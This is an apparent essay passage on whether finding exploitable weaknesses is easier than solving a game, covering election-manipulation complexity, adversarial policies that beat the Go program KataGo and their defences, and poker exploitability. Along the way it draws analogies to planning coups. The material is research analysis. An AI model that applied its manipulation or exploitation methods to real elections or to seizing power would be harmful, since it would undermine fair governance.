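The fifth officer's true ranking is A, B, C, D. If the officer votes honestly, B wins by a point, but the officer can make A win by a point by ranking B last. B's two supporters could respond by ranking A last, voting B, C, D, A. B and C would then tie for first with 9 points each, although four of the five officers put C in the bottom half of their true rankings.

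### The proposal

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) accepted that some false ballot will always work. They asked whether a voting rule could make that ballot too hard to find while keeping the votes easy to count.

The Borda count fails this test. To find a winning ballot, a manipulator can put their favourite first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can take those points without overtaking the favourite. In the example, A goes first and finishes on 10. B can't go second, because that would bring B to 11, but C can. D can go third, which leaves B last. If no candidate fits in some place, no winning ballot exists. For 20 candidates this takes at most 400 checks, although there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible ballots. The same procedure also works against plurality voting, where each voter's first choice gets one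 vote, and several rules based on head-to-head contests.

Chess federations have used a rule called *second-order Copeland*, with small variations, to break ties. Candidates score by the number of rivals they beat head to head, and ties go to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up a ballot can help whoever beat that candidate, so a manipulator can't fill the places one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a ballot that makes the manipulator's preferred candidate win under this rule is NP-complete.

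In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for *single transferable vote*, or STV, which elects Ireland's president and Australia's House of Representatives. With one seat to fill, it is also called instant-runoff voting. The count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until somebody has a majority. A voter can sometimes help a favourite by ranking a weak candidate first, if this causes a dangerous rival to be eliminated instead of the weak candidate. Each elimination transfers ballots, so the later effects are hard to work out.

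The hard problem is determining whether a manipulator who knows every other ballot can cast one that elects a particular candidate. The difficulty grows with the number of candidates, because with only a few, a computer can try every possible ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that cast votes, finds the best false ballot this way. Four candidates allow 24 rankings and seven allow 5,040. For a coalition under STV, *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) gives the running time of the best exact method as proportional to the number of possible rankings times the number of voters.

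Three candidates can be enough to make the problem hard if a coalition's members have different numbers of votes, as shareholders do. Under the *veto rule*, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Suppose a coalition needs at least 12 more votes against each of its candidate's two rivals, and its members hold 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 votes. The only division that works is 7 and 5 against one rival and 6, 4 and 2 against the other. Finding such a division is NP-complete for long lists of members. But if the coalition recruited one more person with a single vote, three other divisions would also work.

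Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved hardness only in the worst case, and would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to abuse, as a cipher has to be. They added that effective rules of thumb might exist, which would make hardness less important as a protection in practice.

### Usually easy

*Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives such a rule of thumb. The manipulators fill in their own ballots any way they like and work out who would win. Then, for each other candidate in turn, they put that candidate first and the original winner last on all their ballots and work out the result again. If the winner changes, they can choose between the two winners. In the officers' election, B wins the first count, and A wins on the first attempt to change the result, when the manipulators put A first and B last.

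Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this works whenever two conditions hold. The manipulators must be able to elect either of exactly two candidates, and if they rank one of these first and the other last, the one ranked last must not win. A rule that usually meets both conditions in manipulable elections is therefore usually easy to manipulate. They tested how often the conditions hold by generating 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and voters who leaned towards a shared ranking, the proportion meeting both conditions approached 100% for every rule as the number of voters grew. With random votes, it still exceeded 70% in large elections.

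A voting rule could make manipulation hard every time by counting a ballot only if it included the answer to a hard factoring problem, but honest voters would have to solve the problem too. Another rule draws two candidates at random and elects whichever one the majority prefers. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, which removes the weakness completely. But in a ten-candidate race, someone who would beat every rival head to head wins only a fifth of the time.

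Hardness can also be a problem for the people running the election. According to Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, a page on Bartholdi's research, it is NP-hard to determine the winner under a rule proposed by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), so doing so could take longer than the winner's term in office.

### Random lies

Another line of research studies manipulation without any search. In *Elections can be manipulated often*, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008) considered a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ballot in an election with three candidates. They proved that this succeeds with "non-negligible probability" under every rule that treats the candidates alike and is far from being a dictatorship. Here "non-negligible" means that as the number of voters grows, the chance of success shrinks no faster than one over some power of that number. The proof assumes that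 each voter is equally likely to have any true ranking of the candidates.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) points out that its result did not bear on computation, because with three candidates a voter has only six possible ballots. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended the result to four or more candidates in *The Geometry of Manipulation*. In their version, the voter lies by randomly reordering four neighbouring candidates in their true ranking, which requires no search however many ballots are possible. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) dropped the requirement that the voting rule treat candidates alike. The two later papers both conclude that computational hardness can't hide manipulations completely.

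However, the guaranteed share of manipulable elections is tiny. For 100 voters and four candidates, Isaksson and colleagues' formula guarantees only that at least one election in about 10^28 is manipulable, even on the most favourable assumptions. Mossel and Rácz's more general formula guarantees less than one in 10^272. They write that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to improve them. The theorems therefore show that opportunities don't become exponentially rare as elections grow, but the bounds are too small to tell us almost anything about an election of ordinary size.

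### Walsh's experiments

*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) directly tested elections of ordinary size, using a program that follows an STV count round by round and checks whether the manipulator's single vote could change who is eliminated next. If the vote could change the elimination, the program searches both outcomes; otherwise it continues without branching. One vote seldom matters in a large election, so the search usually has few branches.

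In the worst case, the best earlier method takes time that grows as 1.62^*m* for *m* candidates, which is more than 10^26 for 128 candidates. Walsh generated elections with equal numbers of candidates and other voters and random ballots, and ran both methods on an ordinary desktop computer of the time:

| Candidates and other voters | Earlier method | Walsh's method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
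| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 6,538 seconds | 177 seconds |

The table gives average times to find a winning ballot or prove that there is none. When the number of voters stayed fixed and only the number of candidates, *m*, rose, the work grew roughly as 1.008^*m*, so 128 candidates multiplied it by less than three. Growth was much faster when both numbers rose, and doubling them from 64 to 128 made the search take nearly sixty times as long. But the slow cases had many voters and many candidates, and in those a single voter had very little chance of changing the result anyway.

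Random ballots might make the problem unusually easy, so Walsh also tried ballots that tended to resemble one another, and ballots sampled from two real decisions. In one, ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. In the other, a university committee had ranked job candidates. The searches remained easy for up to 128 candidates. Almost all of the millions of elections were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe.

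### The square root of the electorate

If computing a false ballot is usually easy, something else must explain why single voters and small groups so rarely decide elections. The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a million people vote for one of two candidates by tossing a coin. One candidate will usually lead by something like 1,000 votes, because random swings grow with the square root of the number of voters. A bloc of extra voters can choose the winner only if it is larger than that lead. (With two candidates nobody needs to lie, but the same arithmetic governs false ballots when there are more.)

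The picture changes if the electorate has a favourite, even a slight one. If each voter has a 51% chance of choosing A, A's expected lead is 20,000 votes:

| Size of the bloc | Chance it can choose the winner, evenly matched candidates | Same, if A has a 51% chance of each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | Practically 0 |
| 100 | 8% | Practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 68% | Practically 0 |
| 3,000 | 99.7% | Practically 0 |
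| 20,000 | Practically 100% | 50% |
| 23,000 | Practically 100% | 99.9% |

In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a general version for rules that give points for each place on a ballot, such as Borda and plurality. When the number of candidates is fixed and voters choose independently, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the electorate almost never changes the result. If the voters also all draw their ballots from the same distribution, a coalition much larger than the square root, but still a small fraction of the electorate, can almost always elect any of the candidates with the highest expected score. It can almost never elect anyone else, so a clear favourite is almost always safe from coalitions of either size.

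*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the threshold to nearly all common rules, including STV. That left open the case of coalitions about as large as the square root of the number of voters, where Procaccia and Rosenschein thought any typically hard cases would be. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) showed that, if every candidate has a real chance of winning, a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly from almost zero to near certainty as it grows through this range. In other problems, such as 3-SAT, the hardest cases cluster where the answer flips abruptly from yes to no, so a smooth rise suggests that manipulation is easy even for coalitions of this size. This evidence is only suggestive, but Walsh's experiments agree with it. Coalitions of exactly the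 square root of the electorate, whose members all cast the same ballot, succeeded about half the time, and the slowest searches involved smaller coalitions that would probably have failed anyway.

A manipulator can also make the problem easier by adding a few votes. For voting rules based on points, *A scheduling approach to coalitional manipulation* (Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, 2010) gives a polynomial-time method that, roughly speaking, succeeds whenever a manipulation exists, provided the coalition can recruit m − 2 extra members, where m is the number of candidates. With five candidates, the hardness of the exact problem therefore forces the coalition to find at most three extra votes, which hardly matters if it already needs thousands to have any chance.

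The choice of voting rule can protect an election better than hardness can. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies a model in which some share of voters hold one particular ranking and everyone else's is random. A coalition can be any size, but all its members must prefer the candidate they are trying to elect to the one who would otherwise win. A large electorate is almost always open to manipulation when the share of voters with the common ranking is below a critical value, which depends on the rule, and almost never when it is above. With four candidates, the critical value is 20% for plurality and about 6% for plurality followed by a runoff between the top two. For STV, any share above zero is enough. The model also predicts well which rules are more vulnerable in real data, including election ballots, although it is less accurate for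 a few rules.

STV therefore resists manipulation in two ways. False ballots that would help a coalition are hard to find, and under Durand's model they usually don't exist. Hardness is the weaker protection, because unlimited computing power would overcome it. The second protection resembles that of an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, who has no weakness to exploit.

### What the defenders of hardness can still say

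Nearly all these results assume that the manipulators know everyone else's ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately, since someone designing a protection should plan for the worst case. Real manipulators know less, and Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved that uncertainty about other people's votes can make manipulation computationally hard. Uncertainty also creates a problem that no amount of computing can solve. In an even contest among a million voters, a bloc of 1,000 would want to know whether the lead is under 1,000 votes, but a poll of 1,000 people typically misses the lead by tens of thousands.

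The theorems also assume that people vote independently, while real voters share newspapers, churches and employers. Suppose the million voters belong to groups of 100 that always vote alike. The typical lead is then about 10,000 votes instead of 1,000, so an attacker needs ten times as many votes. But if each group follows a leader, the attacker only has to win over 100 leaders instead of 1,000 individuals. Correlation therefore makes an election harder to manipulate through scattered individuals but easier to manipulate through the people others follow.

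Manipulation can occasionally be hard to compute. Walsh's *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) studied the veto rule and found difficult cases when coalition members had votes of unequal weight and the other ballots were so strongly correlated that they left the election evenly balanced. Adding a single independent voter made the problem easy again.

Besides casting false ballots, people can interfere with an election through *control*, which means changing who stands or who votes (for example, by adding a candidate who splits a rival's support), or through *bribery*, which means paying people to change their votes. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) found that some voting rules make control computationally hard while others don't. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) studies both control and bribery in parliamentary elections. *Llull and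 Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues that studying worst cases is a necessary first step, because a problem that is easy in the worst case can't be hard in typical ones. It also criticises some work on typical cases for claiming more than it proves.

These points justify the research, but they don't make worst-case hardness a dependable safeguard. For bribery, the number of votes again seems to matter more than hardness. Mossel and colleagues' threshold also applies to a briber who can choose which voters to pay. If the candidates are evenly matched and people vote independently, changing far fewer votes than the square root of the number of voters almost never changes the result.

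### Contests without fixed rules

Elections are unusually convenient targets because their counting rules are public. Conitzer and Sandholm's procedure runs the count repeatedly with different ballots, and Walsh's program does much the same. Someone planning to seize a government has no formula for calculating who will control the capital from the loyalties of fifty garrison commanders, so the ease of manipulating elections is not direct evidence that planning a coup is easy. The hardness proofs don't apply to coups either, because they also require an exact rule.

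The square-root threshold is just as tied to elections, because it applies only when many people have equal votes and decide separately. Seven is about the square root of fifty, but seven commanders out of fifty means little if one commander has all the tanks, or if the other 43 are waiting to see which side is winning.

The finding about favourites probably applies better to seizing power. In the table, a lead of two percentage points raised the bloc needed from about 1,000 to about 20,000, and no improvement in the manipulators' computing would have reduced that number. A government with broad support among the people who carry out its orders has a similar advantage, because an attacker would have to change many minds rather than find one clever plan.

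An attacker might still avoid having to win over voters by breaking the rules. Voting insincerely can at most put a preferred candidate into an office with limited powers, and the officials who count the votes must still accept the result. Someone who wants control of the state has more to gain from deciding who may stand, who may vote and who counts the votes. Even a voting rule that is hard to manipulate offers little protection against that, because it works only if somebody applies it honestly.

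## Experiments on superhuman Go programs

Go has exact rules, a single opponent and unlimited rematches, and it is far too large to solve. This makes it the clearest test so far of the claim that finding an exploitable weakness takes much less computation than solving the game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a perfect strategy exists, but there are about 10^172 possible positions. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026), the programmer David Wu says that people have rigorously solved only boards of about 5×5, and that a proof for 7×7 is probably beyond any existing computer.

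### How KataGo learns

Wu created KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world and free to download. KataGo uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, to turn a board position into a list of promising moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. It improves on these first guesses with tree search. It tries the promising moves, then the promising replies to them, and so on, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

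KataGo's network learns through self-play, in which the program uses search to play against itself. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and which player won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. Wu named the program after *kata*, the movement sequences that karate students practise without an opponent.

There was some reason to expect this training to leave few weaknesses. Self-play should expose flaws that are easy to find, because the opponent can exploit them, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium.

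### Training an adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass during a game, like any player, but it could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position to see the output. It had no access to the network's weights. KataGo's network was frozen, so it didn't learn from its losses.

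The adversary's network started with random weights and learned by a method much like KataGo's. The main difference was that it played against the frozen copy instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions as it began to win, and later allowed KataGo more and more search.

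The first attack this method produced exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then remove the stones they agree are hopeless, but the computer Go rules that KataGo used leave every stone on the board, and an area with enemy stones in it earns its owner nothing. The adversary secured one corner and left hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search, which is still about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

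Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they repeated the procedure against the patched program and found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a loop of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, while the adversary surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, as any amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point and captures the entire loop. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

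This *cyclic attack* also beats the original KataGo, without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only fifty games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be remarkable. The adversary used only 600 visits a move, and giving it more didn't help, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

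Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because computing an exact best response in Go is as infeasible as computing an equilibrium. But an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound. If the players swap colours between games, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so an adversary that wins 97% of games shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

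### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call such a relation *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become less common in games like Go as players got stronger, so that a program good enough to beat every human would be unlikely to lose to a poor player.

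Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo but can't beat a competent amateur, so it must be winning through a weakness specific to KataGo and programs like it. It is much worse at Go than KataGo, and even further from solving the game. If it could also beat competent amateurs, Wang and colleagues might have found only a more efficient way to train a strong Go program, which would be useful but wouldn't show that attacking a program is easier than playing well.

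People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start so large that a human professional would almost never lose with it.

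A match in July 2026 shows how large that handicap is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo and received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate on Shin's time. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points after choosing an opening that used up much of the board, and won the third by 11.5, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. In both wins Shin finished with less than the original head start, so KataGo still played better from there on. The best player in the world thus needed two stones and favourable conditions to win by good play, while an expert who knew the trick could give away nine. (The two opponents were different versions of KataGo with different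 settings, so the comparison is only rough.)

In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even when giving them a nine-stone handicap. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke was sure he would have won in 2017 if he had known this. He may be right about AlphaGo, which learned in much the same way as today's programs, but this is his opinion rather than the result of a new experiment. His claim about today's programs also leaves out several years of work on defences.

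### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of each defended program.

*Positional training* shows KataGo examples of the attack. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions where a cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. It still won by forming loops, but their shape was slightly different.

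They also found an unrelated weakness, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That rule almost never affects which move is best, and Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies.

In *iterated training*, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final program could usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the final program, still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker, since the original version won 66% of games against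 the final one with equal search.

The last defence was a new network design. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost to cyclic attacks.

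The win rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches:

| Defended program | New adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Positional training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
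| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated training | Newly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Ninth of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ninth of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences helped somewhat. At 4,096 visits the original KataGo lost 97% of its games to the original adversary, and no adversary in the table does nearly that well against a defended program at that number of visits. The low-compute adversary that beat iterated training at 512 visits was almost useless at 4,096. The 467% figure is weak evidence of a successful defence, because the transformer was a small research program that had received very little training. Most of the adversary's computing went into the earlier attack on KataGo, and adapting it took less computing than training the transformer.

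### The state of the defence in 2026

These experiments ended in 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since then. Wu told Go Magic in an interview published in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the weakness unsolved as a research problem, because rare failures remain and nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions.

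Other designs may help more than the first transformer did. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But that test used 24 games recorded from the original adversary. Positional training stopped that adversary completely but failed against a new one, so success against old games is weak evidence of safety.

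In mid-2026 KataGo switched to a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the transformer version, and its average strength is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited.

### Why patching one attack was cheap and patching them all was not

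Individual attacks on KataGo have been easier to stop than to find. In iterated training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. KataGo's developers blocked the original adversary by changing fewer than one in a thousand training games.

Each fix covers too few kinds of loop. People usually understand the danger of loops after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of nearly every kind. Wu lists some ways loops differ: their size, whether they have an eye (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive) and how big that eye is, whether the group inside is already dead, how many empty points each group has beside it, and whether there is another loop inside the first. Ten features with two settings each would give 1,024 kinds of loop, and many of these features have more than two settings.

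The attacker doesn't need to explore all of this. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments by the research institute FAR.AI, KataGo's developer explains that an adversary will probably find one or two flaws more or less by accident and then concentrate on those, leaving many others undiscovered. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, although nobody designed the training method to satisfice. It also explains why the defender learns so little from an arms race, since nine rounds of attack might reveal nine flaws out of thousands.

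Attackers can also reuse earlier work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from one that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues estimate that updating it took about 290 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while KataGo's training during that year took about 15,600. Most of KataGo's training was ordinary self-play aimed at general strength, so this comparison isn't a fair measure of what a determined defender could do. Wang and colleagues noticed that an attacker needed more computing to gain each percentage point of win rate after KataGo's defensive training than before it. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

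More search is the other available defence, but it requires extra compute on every move. Going from 4,096 visits to 65,536 takes about 16 times as much compute per move, and the best adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version.

### How cheap the attack was

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on many graphics processors at once, using the equivalent of 2,223 days on one. They estimated this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, while someone who used as much computing as KataGo's training could train an equal program and expect to win half. Solving Go would take more computing than is now available.

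So the attack took far less compute than solving Go would, as the claim requires, but still about a seventh to a tenth of the compute needed to match the defender. Self-play had already removed the easy flaws. When Wang and colleagues tried simple hand-written attacks, none worked well against the patched KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to study, yet as far as the researchers know nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. An adversary also has to lose for a long time before it learns anything useful.

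Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays video football, without training an adversary. The method makes small changes to the positions of the ball and players, and keeps the situations in which TiZero does much worse than another program would. The search found a variety of mistakes, including some involving the offside rule. In a real match, though, an attacker would have to create those situations.

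Once somebody has found an attack, using it can take almost no resources. Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's games alone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several strong programs, including the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt.

### What a frozen copy is worth

Every adversary in these experiments could practise in private against its exact target for as long as the researchers were willing to pay for the computing. Without such practice against a new target, the program that beat KataGo 97% of the time won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs with the same general weakness. Pelrine could adapt the attack to Leela Zero because he understood the idea behind it. Keeping a system secret therefore protects it from an attacker who can only repeat a memorised attack, but much less from one who understands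 why the attack works and can study a similar system.

The copy of KataGo also didn't adapt, so it could lose to the same trick a thousand times without changing how it played. A person would probably catch on after a few losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could adapt by updating themselves while an attacker is still learning, which would give the attacker the harder problem of exploiting an opponent that learns.

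The adversary could also lose practice games without consequence. Suppose instead that each loss had a one in a thousand chance of alerting the defender and ending the campaign. An attacker would then have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 losses undetected, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. A method that starts from random play and learns by losing would almost never last long enough to find the loop.

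An attacker can have all these advantages against a program that anyone can download, but few of them against a government. Someone planning a coup might practise against a simulation of the defenders, but the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest how badly an attack can do when the real target differs from the one used for practice.

A single weakness is also worth far more in Go than it usually is in politics. Capturing one large loop is enough to win under the rules, and KataGo can't continue after the game is over. A government can keep giving orders after it loses a building or a computer network. We therefore can't infer from the win rates against KataGo how often an attacker who exploits one weakness would gain control of a country.

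## Experiments in poker and many-player games

Nobody can solve Go, so KataGo's developers have had to deal with the program's weaknesses as people find them. In one kind of poker, researchers removed nearly every weakness at once by solving the game. Most other successful programs for poker and many-player games neither solve the game nor study their opponents' mistakes. They play well enough to beat people, and some have enormous weaknesses that their human opponents did not find.

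### A solved game

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages. There are four rounds of betting, and a player can fold at any turn, giving up the hand and everything already bet on it. Heads-up limit hold'em, the version with two players and fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 points at which a player must make a decision. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who worked on methods for solving games, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

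*Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Cepheus that played against itself and kept a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. Regret is how much more the program would have earned by taking that action. Cepheus chose actions with more regret more often, a process that approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. The computation used 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, which is about 900 years of work for a single core.

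Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, meaning that it loses that much on average to the best possible counter-strategy. Someone who played that strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

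Bowling and colleagues also compared Cepheus with earlier programs:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Folding every hand loses 750 mbb a hand, and a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a best response to its strategy could have won 235 mbb a hand. Hyperborean 2009 and Polaris lost similarly small amounts to Cepheus, but Hyperborean was almost twice as exploitable. Match results are therefore a poor guide to a program's weaknesses. An equilibrium player also gives up potential winnings, since Cepheus won less than a twentieth of what a best response would have won from Hyperborean 2009.

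### A simple attack on strong programs

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet as many of their chips as they like. The two-player version in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10^160 decision points. The best programs of 2016 solved a much smaller game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then applied the solution to the real game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how exploitable this shortcut left four competition programs. Their attacker begins by treating every pair of private cards the program might hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker looks up how often the program would take that action with each pair and updates the probabilities. The attacker plans only its current bet, which it chooses by estimating the chance that the program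 will fold and its own chance of winning if the program doesn't, assuming that nobody bets again.

This was enough to win more than 3,180 mbb a hand from every program. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the winner of every match among the top three programs had won by fewer than 24 mbb a hand. These losses are good evidence that finding a usable weakness can take far less computation than solving the game.

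But the attacker could look up what the program would do with any hand, which no ordinary opponent can. It also did far better when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet. When it could bet from the first round, it won only 574 to 763 mbb from three of the four programs, because it bet too much before it had learned enough. Against a fifth program, which treated every hand separately, a version of the attacker with few bet sizes lost 536 mbb a hand, although a perfect opponent with the same bet sizes would have won 90. With more bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403 from the same program. A failed search for weaknesses is therefore weak evidence that a defender has none.

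A program's strength also doesn't determine how exploitable it is in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL, the 2022 champion, and the attacker eventually won 90% of games. Rubin then built programs that look ahead before each turn. One was about as strong as ByteRL, winning 50.5% of games against it, but lost only 62% of games to the same kind of attack. A stronger version, which won 56.6% of games against ByteRL, lost 69% to its attacker. As with KataGo, looking ahead reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

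### The trade-off between exploiting and being exploitable

These attackers faced frozen programs and risked nothing. Exploiting an opponent who can respond is riskier, as a small betting problem shows. Suppose the pot has 100 chips and one player, the bettor, is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 chips or nothing. The opponent has a middling hand and can call (match the bet) or fold. In equilibrium, the bettor bets on every unbeatable hand and bluffs with half the worthless ones, and the opponent calls half the time. The bettor then wins an average of 75 chips a hand, counting the pot as winnings.

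Now suppose the opponent is timid and calls only 30% of bets. The bettor can profit by bluffing more, until the opponent notices and starts calling every bet:

| Share of worthless hands the bettor bluffs with | Winnings against the timid opponent | Winnings if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 |
| Three-quarters | 80 | 62.5 |
| All | 85 | 50 |

Bluffing every time gains 10 chips a hand while the opponent stays timid and loses 25 a hand once the opponent stops being timid. A player who keeps bluffing regardless comes out ahead only if the opponent is timid for more than five hands in seven. A poker player who notices the change can return to the equilibrium strategy on the next hand, but a plotter who approaches a garrison commander and has misjudged him can't undo the approach.

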